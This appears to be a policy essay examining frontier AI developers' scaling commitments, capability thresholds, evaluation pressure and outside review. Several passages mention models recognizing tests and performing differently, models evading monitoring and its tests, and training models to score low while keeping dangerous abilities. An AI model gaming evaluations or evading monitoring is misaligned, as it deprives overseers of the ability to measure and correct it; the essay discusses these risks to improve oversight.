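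Developers often argue that if they stopped, less careful companies would take their place. The least careful company cannot truthfully say this, and if an equally careful company would take a developer's place, stopping makes no difference. Some developers may still be wrong about how careful they are compared with their rivals. Companies know little about one another's safeguards and even less about the models their rivals use internally, so each can sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others.

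The argument can also lower standards step by step. For example, two developers might score 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of safeguards while a third scores 2. If each may relax its safeguards because of the laxest company, as long as it stays somewhat stricter, both careful developers can drop to 3. The developer with the weakest protections then sets the standard for everyone, which is what Anthropic warned would happen if the responsible companies paused.

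### The clauses written for careless rivals

METR anticipated the problem in 2023, when it introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies. It suggested that developers include an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it believed that others' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had tried every other way to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

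That duty gave developers a reason not to use the escape clause, because a company that admits its work is dangerous invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. Karnofsky now thinks the wording was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would reveal danger and how much politicians would care. He expects that a developer could use the clause in today's climate without alarming anybody. If he is right, the admission would do a developer little harm, and the duty to make it would not have restrained anyone.

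Developers' own clauses kept parts of METR's idea.

| Clause | What sets it off | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Others' scaling is unacceptably dangerous, and the developer has tried everything else | It may go on scaling, but must declare the danger openly and work with governments to limit everyone | The developer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so endangers the world | It may lower its own required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic |
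| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No particular event, though other developers' failure to adopt similar safeguards counts | It may not adopt some of its own recommended safeguards | Nobody named in the clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its requirements, if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's | OpenAI's leadership, whom the board can overrule |
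| Anthropic in the lead, version 3.0 | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | It delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Anthropic |
| Competitors with strong safety measures, version 3.0 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | It delays until its own safeguards are at least as good | Anthropic |
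| A competitor with a better safeguard, version 3.0 | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Anthropic |

Of the clauses that free a developer from its safeguards, OpenAI's has the most conditions, including a public acknowledgment. It applies when a rival releases a model, which suits misuse risks, because an unguarded model elsewhere makes a developer's own safeguards less useful. But it would allow the slide from 8 to 3 unless OpenAI applied the test of overall risk strictly. Google DeepMind's wording is much looser, since the company could rely on it without identifying a particular rival or telling anybody.

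Under earlier clauses, a developer's safeguards stayed in force unless it had grounds for setting them aside. Under the new appendix in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company goes ahead unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so uncertainty about rivals no longer holds it back. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that a promise to pause whenever evidence about rivals was missing could force a burdensome pause that nobody thought useful. He judged that both the benefits and the drawbacks of the appendix were fairly small.

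Anthropic has a separate procedure for defending a decision on grounds of marginal risk. If it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because others pose that risk too, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and list what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. These requirements keep some of METR's duty to declare the danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, may in effect decide whether it did.

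### Two developers that stopped alone

OpenAI paused in September 2026 and Anthropic delayed in November. Each acted unilaterally, without having promised to, so a developer can stop alone for at least a few weeks. Rivals continued, as the argument predicts. But the argument also requires rivals to become more dangerous because somebody stopped, and no public evidence shows that any did. The two cases are weak evidence, because Anthropic's minimum of six weeks is shorter than the gap of a few months that usually separates American developers, and OpenAI did not say how long its pause would last.

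Both companies complained that pausing hurt them, but the argument is about harm to the world. Losing customers to an equally careful rival hurts a developer but makes nobody less safe. So the complaints are better evidence of the pressure on a developer's judgment than of the danger of pausing.

Anthropic's delay also limits what the argument can justify. If a developer can stop for six weeks without letting a worse developer get ahead, it could have promised to do so in advance. Competition is a reason to refuse an open-ended pause, which might outlast any lead, but not a pause with a fixed maximum length.

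OpenAI responded to its disadvantage by asking for common limits. A developer that sincerely believes it can't stop alone should want rules that would stop everybody. But asking for such rules carries little risk while no government seems ready to impose them, so a developer would show its sincerity better by supporting a specific rule that would slow it down as much as its rivals.

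## The argument that the right threshold cannot yet be written

A binding threshold has to state a specific condition, and developers argue that nobody can yet write a good one. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, or on what safeguards the model would then need. If that is right, a developer that binds itself to a threshold today may choose the wrong one.

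### Gaps in a contract

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what each side must do in some situations that may arise. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of such contracts in 1986, and Hart extended it with John Moore.

Suppose a restaurant agrees to buy "good bread" from a bakery for ten years. Both can taste when the bread is bad, but neither can write a description of good bread that a judge could apply years later. Economists call the quality of the bread observable but not verifiable. In this theory, whoever owns the assets decides what the contract left open. If the bakery owns the ovens, it decides how to bake, so the restaurant will hesitate to build its menu around the bread.

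Anthropic's 2026 threshold for known weapons covers a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. A model that raises a person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 doubles it. Raising the chance from 10 to 15 percent is a smaller proportional increase, but it adds far more successful attackers among the same number of people. Either might count as significant help, and the developer, which owns the model, decides whatever its policy leaves open. The drafter also has to choose what to compare the model with. If the comparison is with last year's models, each new model may add only a little help, even if the total has become large.

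A drafter could settle both questions by choosing an answer. Finding out whether the model helps at all is harder, because the developer cannot check the result directly either. Longer definitions make a condition clearer, and an auditor can verify what the developer already knows, but neither is much use when nobody knows the answer.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected to the theory in 1999, arguing that people who cannot describe a future event may still be able to predict what it would be worth to them. They can then write the contract in terms of that value and describe the event later. Anthropic's 2024 promise to "keep risks below acceptable levels" was somewhat similar, since it named the result and left the details for later. But Maskin and Tirole's solution requires both sides to know the truth by the time the details are filled in and to have a reason to expose each other's lies.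 Outsiders know less than the developer about its models, and even the developer may not know whether the risk is acceptable.

### What happened to the precise rules

Anthropic's first policy had several precise rules, and the company broke or bent some of them within a year. These lapses are weaker evidence against precise rules than they seem.

Anthropic explained that the evaluations ran three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and it judged the results better for the delay. The rule was clear, and a clause allowing a week's grace would have solved the problem. The testers left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers, or giving it many attempts and keeping the best. These techniques were already well known, so thorough testing would have included them without any need for foresight.

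The placeholder autonomy tasks are a better example. The testers thought the replacement tasks better measured work that takes an expert two to eight hours. A developer bound to the placeholders would have had to use the worse tests unless it had let an outsider approve substitutes.

The sixfold buffer between the tests and the danger is the strongest example. Anthropic could not confidently predict that distance with its existing techniques, so its staff relied on observation and rough estimates. The company thought this was safe while abilities grew smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need real predictions later. Redrafting the rule would not have helped, because it depended on a quantity that nobody could measure.

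Anthropic responded by replacing fixed tests with an argued case for safety. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time, but those for weapons have mostly become less specific since 2023. Anthropic has added a number only to its threshold for automated research. A developer that refuses to commit because the science is young should be able to say what it expects to learn and when.

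### The grey zone

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed little risk of helping novices with weapons. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite extensive work, including a well-funded randomized trial. He calls the gap between these two findings the grey zone, and thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that models would visibly cross.

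Karnofsky did not name the trial, whose results had not yet appeared. It may be the one reported that month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer. In this trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks between June and August 2025 that together resemble building a virus from its genetic material. Some were randomly assigned access to AI models, and the rest had only the internet.

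Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 others (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a great deal.

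A trial of this size was unlikely to settle the matter. If AI really doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, the standard formula implies that a trial with 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times in five would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. A developer could therefore shrink some of the grey zone by paying to recruit more people.

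A different test gave a much clearer result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

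At about the same time, one study found that AI greatly helped novices answer questions on a screen, and another found little clear effect on their lab work. Lab work also requires steady hands and a feel for when a cell culture has gone wrong. A threshold that says "significantly help" could refer to either kind of task. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which sets out the industry's methods, treats practical tests with novices as the more direct measure.

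Practical tests are slow, however. The novices in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and by the time the results came out, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that waits for such a trial will be acting on evidence about a model it has already replaced.

Developers can still act when a model is in the grey zone. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold for automated research, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This avoided the question of where the threshold was, though a report is much less demanding than a pause.

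### Looking for a number

The easiest number to write into a rule is the computing power used in training, since a developer knows it before training starts. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models each year.

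A benchmark can no longer show the limits of a model's ability once the model answers nearly every question correctly. Developers justify releases partly by showing that a model falls short of some level of ability, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few remaining tests can show this. It suggests, among other things, using problems that nobody has solved. These would measure higher levels of ability, but the strongest models have since begun to solve them too.

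Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that oversight relies on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may be easy for the next to spot. In one OpenAI study, models that did better in testing also tended to do better in real use, so the scores still helped to rank them. But a threshold also requires an accurate measure of each model's level, which a ranking doesn't provide.

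That weakness also affects Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which depends on whether two years of past progress now take one. Suppose a capability index rose from 100 to 110 and then 120 in successive years, and to 140 in the third. On that index, the pace doubled in the third year. But the developer could instead have reported the logarithm of the same scores, which would rank the models in the same order, and the pace would then have risen by a factor of only about 1.7.

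The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, a calculation outsiders cannot do without the company's help.

Anthropic has tried measuring automation directly. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language report, Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and taken part in more than 90 percent. A rule that applied once AI did half of the research would already apply by the second figure but be a long way off by the first, so its effect would depend on what counts as leading.

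### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if *p* is 1 in 100. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its average loss, and developers then measure its loss on text they kept out of training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

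OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year before one that scored about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay above them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

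This is a clever answer to the problem of incomplete contracts. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what the new abilities would be, but his scheme lets a drafter set a threshold, such as 0.70, without describing the danger. A developer can also watch a model's loss fall during training and stop, whereas most tests of dangerous ability require a finished model.

Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, and it misses improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. Equal drops in loss would also mean larger gains in ability as models approached the floor. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.99 to 0.93 would remove about 15 percent of the avoidable loss, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove over a third.

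His remaining worry was that developers use different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. They also divide text differently. If two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a partial solution from Microsoft, which tested its own model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission. The two companies divide text in the same way, so the model's score of 0.819 is comparable with OpenAI's figures. For other developers, Microsoft suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, so a shared limit would also need a test text that everybody could use and nobody had trained on.

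### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's in-house version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that measures a model's overall ability after all training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, gives the figures.

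| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. thezvi had noticed the same thing in OpenAI's graph, where pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

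Kaplan next objected that a developer could evade the limit, with almost no sacrifice, by changing its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. He also warned that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Its larger pretrained models also did better on its automated tests for misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes those scores harder to interpret.

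Kaplan's first objection rules out loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had not proposed that. The point about cheating is weaker because it also applies to the measures Kaplan prefers. A developer could lower its capability score by putting little effort into prompting the model on the tests, as Anthropic has done by accident. The warning about reinforcement learning is the most troubling, because a badly chosen measure could make AI development more dangerous even if every developer reported it honestly.

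Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside auditors work inside companies. Some of these measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but measurement is again a problem, since a model that can evade monitoring may also evade tests of that ability.

One of his proposals avoids this difficulty by having a developer wait for some time after finishing a new model before using it internally to build stronger ones. The rule would take effect when training ends, which everyone in the company can date, so nobody would have to decide how capable the model is. The argument that thresholds are hard to write therefore does not apply to every useful commitment, and a developer could bind itself to a waiting period now.

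### Binding without the right threshold

A crude trigger that takes effect early may do better than an accurate one that comes too late. Suppose that only one in five models that set off a crude trigger is dangerous, that acting on the trigger means a loss of 1 each time, and that an unprotected dangerous model causes a loss of 30. Acting every time means an average loss of 1 per model, and never acting means an average loss of 6. If the developer waits for an accurate test and half the harm happens in the meantime, that harm alone averages 3 per model. Acting on the crude trigger is best here, even though it is wrong four times out of five.

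The result depends on the cost of acting. It holds at a cost of 1, which represents something like extra filters or an outside review. If the trigger required a long pause at a cost of 10, obeying it would be worse than doing nothing, and waiting for the test would be better than either. The trigger also has to rise and fall with the danger, and a limit on loss alone would have picked out the wrong model in Kaplan's example. Karnofsky adds that people carrying out a rule they find unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. This reply therefore works for modest precautions but not for open-ended pauses. Anthropic's February 2026 policy suggested that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements might be sensible.

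Critics can also argue that uncertainty is a reason for a stricter rule. A drafter can decide in advance how to treat an uncertain estimate, without waiting for better measurement. For example, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's speedup includes the threshold of 2. Anthropic would have to act under a rule that requires action unless the whole range is below 2, but not under a rule that requires action only once the whole range is above 2.

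The default also affects whether developers want better tests. A developer that must act until it has shown that a risk is low benefits from better tests, because they might show that it can stop, whereas one that must act only on proof of danger benefits from vague tests. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, as Anthropic did in 2024. Karnofsky objects that a developer may be unable to prove safety for years, so a strict default that required a pause would come close to a ban. That would be excessive for anyone who thinks one developer pausing alone is useless or harmful, but the objection doesn't apply to a strict default that requires only safeguards.

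When people cannot write a rule, they often agree on a judge instead. Courts decide whether somebody took reasonable care, though no statute lists every careless act. A developer could similarly promise to abide by an outside body's decision on whether a model gives serious help with a weapon, without defining serious help.

This reply is the hardest to answer because a developer can promise to obey a judge without knowing what the judge will find. Anthropic itself wrote in February 2026 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. A judge would need access to the models and, because it would be as unsure as the developer in the grey zone, a default to apply when the evidence is unclear.

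## The argument that heavy consequences distort the test

When a developer judges its own models, a strict trigger can distort the evidence it depends on. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would halt the company, everyone who contributes to the finding has a reason to prefer the opposite result. Without lying, they may look harder for flaws in alarming results than in reassuring ones, or settle close calls in the company's favor.

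Even an honest evaluator may do something similar. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model unprotected means a loss of 30, and that declaring the threshold crossed forces a pause, which means a loss of 10. An evaluator who weighs these losses will declare it crossed only if the chance of danger is above one in three. If declaring it crossed requires only some extra filters, a loss of 1, the same evaluator will do so when the chance is above one in thirty. Under the pause rule, "not crossed" might mean a 2 percent chance of danger or a 30 percent chance, and outsiders cannot tell which. Under the milder rule it means about 3 percent at most, although outsiders then learn less from "crossed".

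Williams and Freund write that Anthropic justified the February 2026 rewrite by this argument and by the behavior of rivals. They add that using an escape clause would not have removed the pressure. A company that may continue only if it adds little to the existing risk has an incentive to argue that it does.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky gives the most direct testimony. He worried about two thresholds in the 2025 policy, CBRN-4 for help to state weapons programs and AI R&D-5 for dramatically faster AI development. He wrote that everybody knew declaring a model over either threshold could do the company extreme damage, because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down alone. He thought the public would gain little in return. He described enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think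 the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to be rid of it.

Employees seldom report this kind of pressure at their own company, so it was probably real. Karnofsky's account is weaker evidence that the pressure changed any finding, because he wanted the consequence removed and gives no example of a judgment it altered. The company may have resisted the pressure every time, or the pressure may have slightly biased every judgment without the company noticing. His account is consistent with either.

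### Two models near the line

Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, described a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document released with the model in November 2025, Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule the threshold out. So Anthropic also relied on opinion, surveying 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model for coding. None believed that it could fully replace such a researcher.

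The company had set a numerical threshold in advance, and when the model reached it, the company turned to softer evidence. This was reasonable, since the benchmarks measured short tasks and a researcher has to stay on course for weeks, but a skeptic would also have predicted it.

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the same scores, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly from staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who noted that only 11 of the 16 had given the reassuring answer at first. Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic of "marking their own homework" and saw room for groupthink and social pressure.

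METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee survey that could easily lean toward low risk. Employees read in its first line that their answers were a main input on whether to rule the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

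Anthropic then sent messages to the five employees who had given more worrying answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic still counted that person in its risk report among those who thought the model fell short. METR saw no reason to believe the messages put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

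Following up on only one side's answers skews a count even if nobody pressures the respondents. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model has crossed a threshold and 12 think it has not, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The first count is 6 for crossing, 3 of them by mistake. If the company checks only with those six, the three who made a mistake change their answers and the count drops to 3. The company never checks with the employee who mistakenly answered that the model had not crossed the threshold, so the final count is lower than the true count of 4.

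Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold had light consequences. Anthropic needed security it already had and a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. That case set the standard for the sabotage reports that Anthropic promised on its newer models. This supports the argument that heavy consequences distort the test, since the company accepted a requirement to write a report without waiting to find that a model had crossed the threshold.

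However, the survey's results leaned toward reassurance at this threshold, where the argument predicts the least distortion. Employees may have overestimated how much depended on their answers, because the survey's title referred to the next safety level, ASL-4.

CBRN-4 had heavier consequences, and Anthropic found no similar way to avoid the judgment. It concluded that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, but called both findings less clear than it would like. In a trial with experts, Opus 4.5 was meaningfully more helpful than earlier models, and Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. People using either model still made errors serious enough to ruin their protocols. Anthropic attributed part of its uncertainty to government restrictions on information about state weapons programs. The judgment that could have hurt the company most therefore rested on some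 of its least clear evidence, and a small bias would have been almost impossible to detect.

### Goodhart and Campbell

Social scientists described this problem in the 1970s. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a central bank uses them to control the economy, because people change their behavior in response. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In one of his examples, from Texarkana, a company that was paid according to how much pupils' test scores improved taught them the answers to questions on the test.

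Under Goodhart's law, a developer subject to a capability trigger might learn to train models that score low on the official tests but keep the ability the tests were meant to detect. Campbell's law works through the people who measure, who may ask a leading question or follow up on only one side. The Opus 4.6 survey looks like a mild case of Campbell's law, and nothing in the system cards suggests the gaming that Goodhart's law describes.

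Neither observation applies only to pauses. A finding is exposed to this pressure whenever someone with a stake in it can influence it, which is always the case when the finding matters to investors, regulators or customers. Removing the pause reduces the stake but doesn't eliminate it, and any finding that people use remains exposed to some degree.

### Reports without punishment in aviation

Aviation offers a well-known example of removing consequences to get honest reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began promising leniency to people who reported their own errors. Pilots were reluctant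 to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which does not punish anyone in aviation, began collecting the reports instead.

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days can escape a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. The error must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA may not use the reports themselves as evidence against the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

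The system has collected a huge number of near-miss reports, but because reporting is voluntary, nobody can use the count to work out how often a type of error happens. NASA can send out alerts but cannot order anyone to fix a problem.

The protection covers only the pilot, so if reports show that a chart misleads crews, the FAA can still change the chart. A developer could similarly protect an employee who says that a model has crossed a threshold, while keeping the safeguards or the pause in place. Anthropic already does this in part by forbidding retaliation against staff who report violations of its rules. But such protection would not relieve the pressure Karnofsky described, which came from the damage to the company rather than fear of punishment. An employee who owns shares and believes in the company's mission has something to lose from a pause even if their job is secure.

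Leniency also works in aviation partly because pilots who keep quiet can still be punished. The FAA may learn about an error from radar or a controller, and a pilot who has not filed a report has no protection. A developer that keeps quiet has less to fear, since outsiders see little of what its unreleased models can do.

### Pressure without a promise

Critics of the distortion argument can point out that companies are under pressure to find their models safe whether or not they have promised anything. Admitting that a model is dangerous may frighten customers, attract lawsuits and delay a launch. The Opus 4.6 system card describes staff using the model to debug its own evaluation software "under time pressure" that did not come from the pause pledge. Anthropic warned that teams in this position may accept code they don't fully understand.

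If the pledge had been the main source of distortion, Anthropic's reports should have become noticeably more candid after February 2026, but the record is mixed. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy relied on the Opus 4.6 survey. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public version of the August report understated how much the company's progress had sped up.

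In November, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for automated research. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Its policy had once required a pause at that point but now required a list of projects, so Anthropic had less reason to wait for firmer data. But the declaration appeared in a share prospectus, where a company can face lawsuits for leaving out a serious risk, and that heavy consequence pushes toward disclosure. The episode therefore supports keeping consequences and attaching them to understatement as much as it supports making them lighter.

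Another objection accepts that heavy consequences distort a company's tests, but concludes instead that somebody else should measure its models when a pause depends on the result. In his review of the new policy, thezvi relays a version of this from the commenter aysja as a further sign that voluntary self-governance has not worked. Enormous sums depend on drug companies' trials, and the usual remedy is a regulator that examines the data and can still refuse approval. Karnofsky favors something inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration for the AI industry as a whole, so he seems to accept that severe consequences can coexist with useful evidence.

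He gives practical reasons for moving slowly on outside review. A reviewer chosen by Anthropic would have great credibility, and if the reviewer were unreasonable, the company would find it hard to argue in public about secret details. Suitable reviewers are also scarce. Many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and could become major donors to them, which makes it hard to find a nonprofit with no apparent conflict of interest. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help such organizations develop, for instance by committing to work with them.

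The last objection is that an honest report may change nothing. If a company has pledged to pause but goes ahead with a dangerous model, it breaks a public promise, and people notice. Williams and Freund expect that a report which finds the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway "will not trigger the same reaction". NASA's aviation reports go to an agency that can ground aircraft, but few readers of a developer's risk report have comparable power.

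### Lighter consequences or an outside judge

Two remedies reduce what evaluators lose if they find that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Lighter consequences reduce the loss for everyone, but give up whatever protection the heavier ones would have provided, including the pressure to build safeguards in time. The other remedy is an outside judge, who has little to lose from the finding, so the consequences can stay heavy. That judge needs skill, access and independence, and the developer has to share some secrets.

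A developer could test whether it needs a lighter consequence. It could randomly split its technical staff in two, ask both halves the same question, and tell only one half that the answers might trigger a pause. A large difference between the halves' answers would show how much the consequence distorts them and would favor lightening it. If both halves gave rosier answers than outsiders with the same evidence, the problem would be the company's own optimism, which a lighter consequence wouldn't fix.

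Repeated results just below a threshold would be another warning sign, because they would be hard to explain by chance. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private August figures, but one such result proves nothing by itself.

So far, outside reviewers have criticized Anthropic's reasoning more than its conclusions. METR accepted the company's low estimate of the risk in August, as it had for the February report, though it thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold. This gives some support to Karnofsky's belief that the company made no unreasonable calls. Outside review was still useful, because METR's criticisms of the survey led to concrete advice, such as offering respondents an answer below 1 percent and avoiding wording that assumes the result.

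However, the reviewers were not fully independent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication, though the company removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November study of how fast the company's research was accelerating, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but readers could not check them. Embedded evaluators may see more, but they too would depend on the company for access.

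An outside judge can also come under pressure once the verdict matters. Bank supervisors have delayed acting on their own triggers even though they do not own the banks they oversee. METR made all of these judgments when no pause depended on them, so we cannot tell from its record how well an outside judge would resist pressure if a pause did depend on its judgment.

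## What happens when a promise can be enforced or is broken

METR and other outside reviewers can criticize a developer that departs from its published policy, but they can't fine it or order it to stop. Attorneys general and regulators can ask a court to do both, and investors can sue for their losses. Until recently they could rely only on general laws against deception and fraud, but since January 2026 California has also had a statute written for frontier developers.

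### Deception and securities law

A company that doesn't follow its own policy can be liable under consumer-protection law for misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states have long used such laws against firms that broke their own privacy policies. A developer runs the same risk if it says it tests its models in a sealed environment but knows the environment isn't fully sealed.

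A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court, because changing one's mind isn't lying. A prosecutor would usually have to show that the company never meant to honor the promise, or that it continued to advertise it after deciding to drop it. Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge openly, before any pause was due, which left prosecutors little basis for a case.

A 2004 privacy case comes closer to covering a company that rewrites its promise. The FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, of renting out customers' data after promising not to. Gateway had then rewritten its policy to allow this, and the FTC called it unfair in itself to apply the new version to data the company already held. But Gateway's customers had handed over data they could not take back, while people who relied on Anthropic's pledge mostly gave it their labor or political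 support, which consumer law protects much less.

The states' recent cases concern what companies said about present facts. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, alleging that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

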